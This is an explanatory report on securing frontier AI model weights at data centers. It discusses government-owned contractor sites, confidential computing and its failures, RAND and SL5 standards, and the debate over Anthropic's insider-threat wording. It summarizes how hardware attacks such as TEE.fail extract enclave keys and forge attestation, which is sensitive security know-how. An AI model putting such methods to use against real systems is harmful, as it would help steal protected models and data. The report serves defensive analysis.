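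Paducah and Savannah River have since found partners, as has Portsmouth, a former enrichment plant in Ohio that was not among the four.

| Site | Private partner | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | A consortium led by SoftBank, with the utility American Electric Power | Announced in March 2026, with a data center of 10 gigawatts planned |
| Savannah River | Amentum, an engineering contractor | Chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
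| Paducah | Brookfield, an investment firm, which will develop and operate the data center | Chosen in July 2026, with 1.8 gigawatts planned |

Paducah was itself a GOCO plant, once run by Union Carbide. Under the new plan, private partners will pay the whole $100 billion, about 70% of it for equipment such as servers and chips, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). In July, Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the space. The completion date is 2031 according to WTOP News, but 2032 according to the partners' joint statement in Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*.

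Federal land therefore doesn't come with federal security. An AI laboratory at Paducah would depend on Brookfield or its contractors for security, much as it would at a private site, unless the lease requires cleared staff or government inspections. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts 600 permanent jobs at the site, but the Department's public plans do not mention who will vet those workers. Cleanup crews will also be working on the surrounding land until about 2065.

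Housing frontier AI work at these sites could even add a security risk. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that much of the work around nuclear sites happens on unclassified networks. If frontier AI work shares those networks, a spy who breaks in to steal an AI company's secrets might also find nuclear information.

### The break-in at Y-12

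Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) sites have armed guards, cleared staff and federal inspectors, but their defenses have failed badly. Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge. They painted slogans and hammered on the wall of the building that stores much of the country's weapons-grade uranium, but didn't get inside.

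That August, the Department's Inspector General reported that guards had been slow to respond to alarms. Some people inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months, one of many items awaiting repair.

Two companies shared responsibility for security under separate contracts with the NNSA. B&W Y-12, the main contractor, maintained the cameras and sensors, and WSI supplied the guards. When equipment failed, the site relied on extra patrols instead of prompt repairs, so WSI's guards were making up for B&W Y-12's repair backlog. The Inspector General criticized the heavy use of such substitutes.

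The NNSA's policy at the time also let the contractor, B&W Y-12, do much of the checking of its own performance, and federal staff relied on the results. Federal officials at the site knew about the repair backlog but told investigators that they no longer felt able to intervene.

Separately, the Inspector General found that a test of the guards' knowledge had leaked before the guards took it. Federal officials had sent the test to B&W Y-12's managers for checking, and a copy reached WSI. An inspector later found a copy in a patrol vehicle.

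After the failure, the government penalized the contractors, ending WSI's contract within months and cutting B&W Y-12's fee by about $12 million. A rival group later won the contract to run the plant. But the annual grades that were supposed to reward good security had not prevented the failure.

Many private data centers divide the work similarly between a landlord and a neocloud. Y-12 also had resident federal inspectors, who still missed or tolerated the problem.

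### The archivist at Los Alamos

Stealing model weights is more like stealing documents than uranium, so an earlier case at Los Alamos is a closer comparison. In October 2006, police searching a trailer in a drug investigation found classified papers from the laboratory and memory sticks that held more. Jessica Quintana, an archivist with a security clearance who worked for a subcontractor, had taken them home. She had been scanning old documents in a secure room and said she wanted to catch up on work. There was no evidence that she had passed the files to anyone, and she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

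The Inspector General's report that November described failures in managing the classified computers. Staff had left open ports through which a user could copy files, and some racks were unlocked. People had access to machines they weren't entitled to use. Some system administrators effectively supervised themselves and could override the controls. At an AI data center, any of these failures could expose a checkpoint, and a current memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold two terabytes.

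The Inspector General found that monitoring by both the laboratory and federal officials was inadequate. Los Alamos National Security had taken over from the University of California only four months earlier, and the archivist worked directly for a third organization. In 2007 the Department proposed to fine the university $3 million and Los Alamos National Security $300,000.

These two cases show that clearances, fences and penalties fail when nobody makes sure that cameras are repaired and ports are closed. They don't show that GOCO sites are less secure than private ones, because the public learns much less about private failures. The Inspector General can publish findings that embarrass both the contractor and the Department, and Congress can hold hearings on them. A neocloud's customers would normally learn about a similar mistake only if the company told them.

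### Proposals to run frontier AI this way

Several proposals would give the government a larger role in frontier AI, but they differ on what it should own.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. According to Cowan's *The Soldier's Servant*, the plan would give leading AI, cloud and data center companies multiyear contracts and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for supplies. The program could lead to government-owned sites run by contractors, but it could equally pay for machines the companies own.

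The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a government-funded center run by a private organization, the same legal form as Los Alamos. The center would mainly provide technical expertise to the Commerce Department.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would leave the data centers private, but it argues that AI developers and data center operators can't protect their systems against sophisticated adversaries on their own. Rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes that the government speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least five gigawatts in return for stronger security. Companies could then spend heavily on security without falling behind competitors that spend less.

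Others want the public to own the companies themselves. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government only a 5% stake, according to *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026). That stake would give federal officials no more access to the servers than GIC would get from owning part of Anthropic's buildings.

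Adam Thierer opposes the move toward government control of AI in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees calls for such control as a pattern that recurs with every major technology. There are four main practical objections to a GOCO site in particular.

Government projects have a reputation for delay, and a frontier laboratory can't wait years for machines. The Paducah campus will take until at least 2031, while xAI brought its first Colossus cluster online in 122 days. Supporters of government-owned, contractor-operated sites can answer that Paducah is a private project that also needs a new gas plant, and that DuPont had the first large reactor at Hanford running about a year after construction began. But Hanford had wartime priority over other users of labor and materials, and a modern site would probably need similar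 priority to match that speed.

Contractors don't have to follow civil service pay scales, which is one reason for the GOCO form. But federal law generally caps the government's reimbursement for one employee's pay at several hundred thousand dollars a year, and leading AI researchers earn far more. The solution is to keep the researchers on the AI company's payroll and use the contractor for guards, technicians and system administrators. This works well for running a finished model, as at Los Alamos. It is harder during training, when researchers need constant access to the machines and the changing weights.

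The Department's highest clearance can take many months, and noncitizens, who make up a large part of the AI workforce, generally can't get it. A site could require it only for people who touch the hardware or hold administrator accounts. Most researchers could then keep working, but some people with access to the weights would not be vetted for a clearance. Vetting also doesn't catch everyone, since the archivist at Los Alamos had passed it.

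A government that holds a model's weights could use the model in ways its developer opposes, or refuse to give it back. In June 2026 the US government influenced access to models it did not hold. It ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, and Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to comply. The White House also asked OpenAI to restrict a new model, and Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

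Supporters of public ownership can argue that these events weaken the objection, because the government can already control a release without owning any servers. But restricting a model is different from running it. Anthropic could turn its models off and argue publicly that the order was unjustified. On a government machine with no outside connection, officials could keep using a model after its developer withdrew support, perhaps without its safeguards. A contract could forbid that, but the developer would have trouble detecting a breach.

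Foreign customers might also object. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted nobody abroad would trust a company partly owned by the US government, just as Americans distrust the Chinese firm Huawei. Kalash thinks a limited public stake without control could make AI companies more legitimate at home. A GOCO site used only for government work, like Venado, largely avoids this problem with foreign customers, because their data never goes there.

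### What a private contract could copy

An AI laboratory could write much of the Los Alamos arrangement into a contract with whoever runs its site, but other parts depend on powers that only a government has.

| Feature of a GOCO site | Could a private contract copy it? |
|---|---|
| Part of the operator's fee depends on an annual security grade | Yes |
| The owner can replace the operator and keep the staff | Yes, if the contract requires the old operator to release them |
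| The owner's inspectors work at the site | Yes, with access to logs and to the halls |
| Couriers deliver weights to a network with no outside connection | Yes |
| An independent body publishes its findings about failures | In principle, but few companies would agree to it |
| Background investigations use government and intelligence records | No, private employers see much less |
| Guards have federal powers of arrest and rules on deadly force | No |
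| Special criminal penalties protect the secrets | No, although laws against stealing trade secrets already cover private weights |
| The government pays for accidents beyond the operator's means | Only up to what the laboratory itself can afford |

A laboratory should be careful about grading its operator's security each year, because at Y-12 the contractor's self-assessments hid the problem. The laboratory could have its own staff test the operator without warning, and pay for repairs separately so that nobody saves money by postponing them. One company should also be responsible for both the alarms and the people who respond to them.

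The government can use some of its security powers to protect a private site without owning it. It already clears the employees and buildings of private companies that do classified work, and its intelligence agencies can warn a company about a specific threat. A commercial AI campus doesn't automatically qualify for those clearances, because ordinary model weights aren't classified. Congress or the administration would have to extend the clearance system, or give the laboratory classified work that justified clearing the people who run its machines.

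## Can encryption inside the chip replace control of the building?

Inspectors, escorts and annual grades are meant to make an operator's staff behave. Confidential computing, which protects data even while the chip is processing it, is meant to make their behavior matter less. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as a separation of roles in which a cloud provider runs the chip, a company such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. If the separation were complete, a laboratory could rent machines from a rival without worrying about who could enter the building.

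### From encrypted file to running model

Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. Other programs on the machine, the host's operating system and the hypervisor can't read its memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's data center GPUs have had a similar mode since the H100.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) contains a reference design for running a secret model on somebody else's machines. With an Intel or AMD processor and Nvidia GPUs, the sequence is roughly this:

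1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and uploads the file to the provider's storage. The decryption key stays in a key service.
2. The provider starts a protected virtual machine. Before its software runs, the processor's security hardware computes a fingerprint of that software.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for. Each GPU signs a similar statement about itself. These statements are the attestation.
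4. The virtual machine sends the statements to the key service, along with a new public key that it has just generated in protected memory.
5. The key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with its approved list. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the new public key, so that only this virtual machine can open it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, encrypts them again for the trip across the server's wiring, and sends them to the GPUs, which decrypt them.
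7. The GPUs run the model and exchange results over encrypted links.

In another version, the key goes straight to the accelerator, and the main processor only passes along data it can't read. Both versions still decrypt the weights, because methods for computing directly on encrypted data are not mature enough for AI inference, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note.

Sources disagree on whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *C8s* describes it as encrypted. According to *CloakLM*, Nvidia's hardware controls who may read that memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, because decrypting them on every pass would slow the model too much. The SL5 draft agrees with *CloakLM*.

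The links in step 7 are another weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave out the links between accelerators, although a two-terabyte model needs many accelerators. *CloakLM* reports that Nvidia encrypts the links between GPUs in the same protected group. But every participating machine needs the protection, and any unprotected server exposes its share of the model.

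### Who drops out of the trusted computing base

The table follows the trust model in *C8s*, whose authors work for the company that develops the system.

| Party | Does secrecy still depend on it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators of the host and hypervisor | No | They see only encrypted memory |
| Administrators of the Kubernetes scheduler | No | Each machine refuses software that isn't on a signed list |
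| Storage and network providers | No | They handle only encrypted data |
| Chip makers | Yes | They sign the firmware and vouch for the chip's identity |
| Software inside the protected area | Yes | It handles the readable weights |
| Key service | Yes | It decides which machines receive the key |
| Whoever racks and cables the machine | Yes | It could attack the chips physically |

The last row is a stated assumption: *C8s* leaves out of scope anyone with sustained physical access to the machine.

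The rows marked "No" concern secrecy only. An operator can still switch the machines off or refuse to start a job, so confidential computing would not stop SpaceX from taking back its GPUs. *C8s* also doesn't protect against bugs in the laboratory's own software, or against a customer who copies a model's behavior by asking it many questions.

The software inside the protected area has to be checked separately, because a fingerprint identifies a program without showing that it is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code, rebuild the program and check that the result is identical to the one in use. If the provider alone builds the program, the laboratory can't rule out a hidden function that leaks the weights. The build machines become a target if the laboratory builds it. An attacker could also start a retired version with a known flaw, and the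 chip would correctly attest to it, so the key service has to drop each old version from its approved list.

### Where the key service runs

A laboratory can put the key service in three places, and the choice can undo the rest of the design.

The easiest option is the provider's own key service, which usually has built-in support for checking attestations. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider has physical and network access to that service, so it could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights. The laboratory would have shut out the provider's server administrators but would still have to trust the staff who run the key service.

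A laboratory can also run the service on its own machine, perhaps at another provider. The first provider then has no part in deciding whether to release the key, but the laboratory has to build the service securely and check the attestations correctly. An error in that check could release the key to a malicious program.

The third option is to generate the key inside the protected enclave and keep it there. RAND's 2024 report effectively requires this at SL4 and SL5, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. This is awkward because some current enclaves have no permanent storage, so one has to keep running to preserve the key. For especially risky models, their paper also suggests keeping the key service disconnected until a machine needs to load the weights.

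All of this applies to a finished model. If a laboratory trained the model on the same provider's machines without protection, the provider's staff have already had a chance to copy it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two remedies. One is to tighten security on the training servers and then destroy every unencrypted copy. The other is to train inside the protected area from the start, though they leave the design of this to others. Training there would also keep the weights from the laboratory's own researchers, who now work with them directly.

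### Blackwell, Vera Rubin and Ascend-CC

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs offer confidential computing, but according to Thiergart and colleagues, their memory isolation and checks on code depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor. *C8s* likewise calls the main processor the anchor of trust. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection can therefore undermine Nvidia's. Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

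Their SL5 draft asks for an accelerator that can do more by itself. It would:

- block the main processor from its memory, whatever software the host runs;
- keep its keys in a secure component that the host can't reach;
- encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators;
- run only signed code;
- detect tampering around its compute cores and memory, and perhaps erase its data in response.

Even if all code is signed, a hostile host might combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. According to the draft, current products have no defense against this. One remedy it considers promising is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for the Ascend AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. Ascend-CC leaves the main processor out of the trusted computing base. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that operations arrive in an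 approved sequence. An American laboratory is unlikely to run its models on Huawei chips, but other chip makers could also adopt a design that excludes the main processor from the trusted computing base.

The other remedy is to combine operations into larger programs and verify in advance that these programs cannot leak data, individually or in combination. A laboratory could do this without a chip maker's help, but it would take more engineering. New hardware features take years, so the draft recommends that laboratories approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed.

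Nvidia presents Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, as its first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, covering the main processors, the GPUs and the links between them. This implies that Blackwell racks don't offer the same protection. Nvidia also makes the main processor, Vera, so a laboratory would no longer depend on Intel or AMD but would depend more heavily on Nvidia, which would vouch for every major chip in the rack. These are the manufacturer's claims, and they don't cover attackers who can physically tamper with the rack.

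Estimates of the slowdown vary. *CloakLM*, citing earlier work, puts the added delay at about 10 to 20% and gives this as a reason why most inference runs unprotected. Nvidia advertises almost the same throughput on Blackwell with protection on as with it off. Recent deals cost roughly $16 million per megawatt a year, so a laboratory with a 100-megawatt cluster would pay $160 million to $320 million a year to replace 10 to 20% of its output. If Nvidia's figure holds for large models, cost is a weak reason to leave the protection off.

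### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

*CloakLM* proposes a way to hide model weights that sit readable in GPU memory. Serving software normally loads a model into large, regular blocks, which lets someone with a raw copy of the memory work out which numbers belong to which layer. *CloakLM* cites earlier research in which an observer reconstructed a neural network exactly from the traffic between processor and GPU. Its method shuffles the layers and scatters the memory pages, while the serving software keeps a map of their locations. It also limits how much data an observer could extract through the server's wiring. The method needs no new hardware, and *CloakLM* reports close to normal speed on the open models LLaMA and Qwen.

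Its goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy". An attacker who takes over the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware can read the map, and the paper doesn't claim to prevent this.

*CloakLM* and *C8s* therefore make nearly opposite assumptions. *C8s* assumes that the people at the rack can be trusted but the software around the model cannot, while *CloakLM* assumes that the serving software can be trusted but the surrounding hardware cannot. A laboratory could hinder both kinds of attacker by running CloakLM inside a protected virtual machine. The combination would still fail if an attacker got the key service to release the key, because the attacker could then load the model normally, with their own map.

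### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 broke

Researchers have repeatedly shown that protected chips can lose their secrets.

| Attack | What it broke | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | Secrets under Intel's older SGX protection, on servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access to the server |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Keys under Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP on newer servers with DDR5 memory, including some attestation keys | Physical access and control of the operating system |
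| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, May 2026 | The root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors | Software alone |

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix carried out the TEE.fail attack. It worked on fully updated machines that the manufacturers' own checks rated as trustworthy. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), whereas earlier academic estimates ran to about $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes. Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a summary of press coverage, gives three minutes and adds that the attacker must also have taken over the operating system's kernel. Either time would fit into an ordinary repair visit.

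The loss of attestation keys is the most serious result for model weights. The researchers forged a statement from an Intel processor, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though the fingerprints in it were nonsensical. They also used stolen keys to make AI jobs running unprotected on Nvidia GPUs appear protected. In the loading sequence, the key service would accept the forgery at step 5, and the laboratory would send the weights' key to a machine that the attacker could read.

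If the key service accepts any genuine Intel or AMD chip, an attacker could buy a server, extract its key, and use it to forge the statement outside the laboratory's data center. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service. A laboratory can reduce this risk by approving individual chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes something similar, adding an organization's endorsement to the chip maker's. Such approval helps against outsiders but not against a dishonest operator, whose chips would be on the approved list.

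The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to make an owner's attempt to reach the data "not an economically or logically viable attack", rather than promising absolute secrecy. TEE.fail weakens the economic part of that aim. Its equipment fits the budget that RAND assigns to an amateur, though the attack requires more than an amateur's skill. By comparison, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

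### What the chip makers replied

Intel had already ruled such physical attacks out of scope, and it announced in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research did not change this. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix. A simple fix may not be possible because, according to *TEE Anchor*, the repair requires changes to the memory-encryption hardware inside the processor. An older consumer version of SGX resisted this kind of attack, but it has been discontinued, partly because of its performance. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware is "not realistic as of 2026".

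Chip makers can reasonably argue that they sell protection against software, and that their customers mostly use data centers with guards and cameras. *TEE Anchor* also reports that machines in tightly guarded data centers resist these attacks better. But a laboratory that distrusts its operator can't rely on the guards, because they work for the operator or its landlord.

Software-only attacks threaten the central promise of confidential computing. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one against AMD's Milan processors, which date from 2021. A chip's attestation key derives from its root secret, so anyone who has the secret can make a compromised machine look fully updated. The attack presumably requires administrator rights on the host, which a rogue cloud employee or an intruder in the management plane would have. A laboratory can refuse to release keys to Milan machines,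 and servers built for recent GPUs generally use newer processors.

There are other cases besides Milan. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from protected hardware, and a flaw Google found in 2025 in AMD's checks on its processors' internal code. Manufacturers can fix many software flaws with an update, so a laboratory can keep up with them by following the warnings and removing old versions from its approved list, but it can't expect such an update for TEE.fail.

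### RAND's secure inference data center

The leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth. But the most ambitious published design for running a trained model also includes strict control of the building.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that would protect trained models at SL5. Each site would divide its system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the rules for passing data between the parts are correct. They would also remove unneeded features, down to the circuits, leaving less to check and attack.

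The design limits physical access, outside connections and changes to the software. RAND accepts that these limits make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A laboratory that serves millions of customers and updates its model every few weeks could not easily work this way, and the design does not cover training.

RAND says the sites need only proven technology and could be built today, but this is an engineering judgment about a design, and RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step. If the judgment is right, a government or laboratory that wants SL5 for one important model doesn't have to wait for a tamper-resistant accelerator, though it does have to control the site.

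### What chip encryption changes in each arrangement

To carry out an attack like TEE.fail, the operator needs someone at the rack and control of the host's software. How much chip encryption protects against such attacks depends largely on how an arrangement divides these between companies.

| Arrangement | Whom it can shut out | Who could still reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Public cloud, dedicated region or dedicated campus | Curious administrators, and intruders in the management plane | The provider, which controls both the hall and the host |
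| Reserved cluster at a neocloud | Staff who hold the BMC passwords, probably, and the landlord's technicians working alone | The neocloud, or its repair crew working with an administrator |
| Leased hall or build-to-suit site with the laboratory's own machines | The laboratory's own administrators, and landlord staff working alone | A landlord's technician with help from an insider at the laboratory |
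| Self-operated campus | The laboratory's own administrators | Repair staff working with an administrator |
| Government-owned site run by a contractor | The contractor's administrators | The contractor or the government |

These answers assume that the laboratory has turned the protection on, runs the key service outside the operator's control, and accepts only current chips. They also assume that the chip maker is honest and is not the operator.

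Chip encryption helps a laboratory most when it rents from an ordinary cloud or a neocloud. AWS already claims that its Nitro design keeps its staff out of customers' memory. Confidential computing on Intel, AMD or Nvidia chips would let a customer check part of such a claim using the chipmaker's signature. The gain is larger at a neocloud that makes no comparable promise. An employee there who can reset a server and reach its console would find its memory encrypted. An outsider who had stolen that employee's password would find the same, and would have to recruit somebody in the building.

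Encryption inside the chip gives much less protection against the company as a whole, or against a government that can compel it. SpaceX employs or hires the people at the rack and presumably controls the host machines at Colossus. Anthropic would therefore still be relying on the contract and on SpaceX's wish to keep its customers. It isn't public whether Anthropic uses confidential computing there.

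A laboratory can improve its position by keeping either remote administration or physical access under its own control. It might rent machines from a neocloud, let the neocloud manage them remotely, and post its own guards at a cage around them, as Lambda allows. Encryption would then protect against the neocloud's administrators, and the cage against its technicians, who could enter only under escort. The guards would have to watch closely, since a technician may need only a few minutes with an open server to compromise it.

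## Do laboratories' commitments and published standards treat the operator as a threat?

Chip encryption doesn't protect a laboratory from a company that controls both the data hall and the machines. The laboratory therefore has to decide whether its security rules should treat that company as a possible thief. In November 2025, a public argument began over whether Anthropic's rules did.

### The dispute over Anthropic's policy

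The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models with certain dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Anthropic promised that under ASL-3 it would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it named the attackers it had in mind.

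| Covered by the standard | Left out |
|---|---|
| Activist and criminal hackers, and terrorist organizations | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About 10 non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to build new kinds of attack |
| Employees with no access to systems that process model weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it |
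| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders working for a state |

"Sophisticated" here referred to a person's access, not their skill, so a junior technician with a badge for the server hall could be a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker without access would be a basic one. This exclusion was new, as Anthropic had explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" before May 2025.

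Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the company was probably breaking its promise. He posted the argument on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. His reasoning ran as follows:

1. Customers can use Claude in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud regions, so copies of the weights must be in many of those companies' data centers.
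2. Anthropic probably can't see the cameras or check the entry logs there. Even if it could, the provider could mislead it about where the machines are.
3. A senior executive could therefore send the provider's own espionage team to the machines, or have it divert the traffic that sets up a new Claude server.
4. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could extract the weights from a running machine.
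5. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for those of its cloud partners.

The claim about physical access depends on what protections each site uses. Habryka pointed to the confidential inference paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and inferred that most of its recommendations were not yet standard practice. Physical attacks on protected chips, such as TEE.fail, support his view. He objected that Anthropic's actions didn't match its written promise, though he did not think its choice of hosts was especially reckless.

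Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft has a team capable of such a theft, and roughly a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He expected a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's emissions fraud if it happened. He offered no data for these guesses.

Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, objected on X that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain, and that its executives could go to prison. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude raises its chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value, so the theft would be worthwhile only if getting caught cost less than 30% of that value. This calculation leaves out the executives'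 fear of prison, which is probably the strongest deterrent.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change excluding sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

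Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied that the policy did not cover the threat Habryka described. He doubted that the cloud companies have teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI is far more capable. With models at this level, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups. He thought Anthropic needed security that would stop most opportunistic attackers in order to contain that risk.

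Clinton's and Karnofsky's answers are compatible if an executive at Amazon or Google counts as an "insider". Anthropic could then apply the same protections on a partner's machines as on its own without promising anything about the people at the partner who can access those machines.

### Whether a partner's staff are insiders

The wording of version 2.2 supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached its definition of insiders to the phrase "internal employees". It justified the May 2025 change by arguing that the relatively small number of employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. A separate clause required it to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment. Habryka also consulted 5 to 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, who read the policy as he did.

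Karnofsky cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose definition of an insider includes contractors and vendors with regular access. He argued that this broader category is natural because people with authorized access pose similar problems whoever employs them. Companies also have their own reasons to keep that group small and vetted.

The two readings exclude different numbers of people. Habryka estimated that the broad one would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the readers he consulted had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, and thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber any outsiders in the category. But the policy referred to access to systems that process the weights, which many more people have. Karnofsky later explained that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights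 themselves, and that he couldn't find out why Anthropic had chosen the other wording.

Karnofsky's view of the risk is reasonable for a standard aimed at terrorists, since a cloud company that stole Claude would want to use it to compete, not to make a weapon. But besides executives, the broad reading leaves out a technician whom a criminal gang bribes to copy the weights, and criminal gangs were on Anthropic's list of attackers to stop.

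Anthropic had also published a non-binding list of planned ASL-3 measures in October 2024. It included requiring several people to approve access to weights, temporary permissions, regular audits of Anthropic's cloud settings, and fake model weights planted to expose intruders. Nearly all these measures control Anthropic's own staff and accounts. They could catch a hacker using a stolen Anthropic login, but not a cloud provider's technician reading a server's memory directly.

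Habryka suggested that Anthropic make an explicit exception for major cloud providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer or revised wording in the next version.

### Anthropic's policy in 2026 and its rivals' frameworks

Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in force from July, no longer lists the attackers that the company promises to resist or includes the clause on partners' environments, and it still does not define "insider".

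The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The matching recommendation is that developers make a strong case that individuals and relatively small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including by stealing weights. This threat is close to the one Karnofsky described. If an executive at a cloud company stole Claude, Anthropic would no longer clearly have broken a written promise, because it no longer makes one about corporate espionage.

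For more dangerous models, such as those that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, but it doesn't commit to reaching that level alone. It says companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, but if Anthropic and Google both joined one, Anthropic could exclude Google from the threats it defends against while running Claude in Google's data centers.

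Anthropic now deals with hosting companies mainly through contracts. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships. Anthropic requires vendors that host its data or infrastructure to have a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications. These are the company's own descriptions, and the contracts are not public.

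Outsiders will learn only a little more from the Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. The reports must describe its security measures, but Anthropic can redact sensitive details about the organizations it works with. The February 2026 report covers model weight security in an appendix of about two pages. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's procedures, but not whether the security works.

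Google DeepMind is in a different position because its parent company runs most of the machines its models use, and Google's technicians are internal employees under any definition. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend RAND security levels for particular dangerous abilities, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Outside operators matter to Google mainly when it rents computing from SpaceX or puts servers in another company's building.

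OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's. Its Preparedness Framework requires security controls for a model that reaches "High" capability. Staff at Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon run many of the machines that OpenAI's models use, so OpenAI needs its partners' cooperation to protect those models.

### What the SL5 draft would ask of an operator

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is much stricter about who may touch the machines. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to make the switch within six months of deciding to do so. The standard is mainly for laboratories close to automating their own AI research.

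Colocation providers joined the draft's technical group of about 100 people, and data center operators and chip makers gave advice alongside laboratory executives. The acknowledgments include Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Jason Kichen, the security chief of Fluidstack, which supplies several of Anthropic's sites. This shows that operators know about the rules, but an acknowledgment doesn't mean that they endorse the rules or would accept them.

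The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, must be escorted by one of these people throughout the visit, and the site logs what they do. To reach the top level, a person fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances and is interviewed. The employer also interviews their references and repeats the screening every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may not be enough against a state, and that privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely an employer can monitor people.

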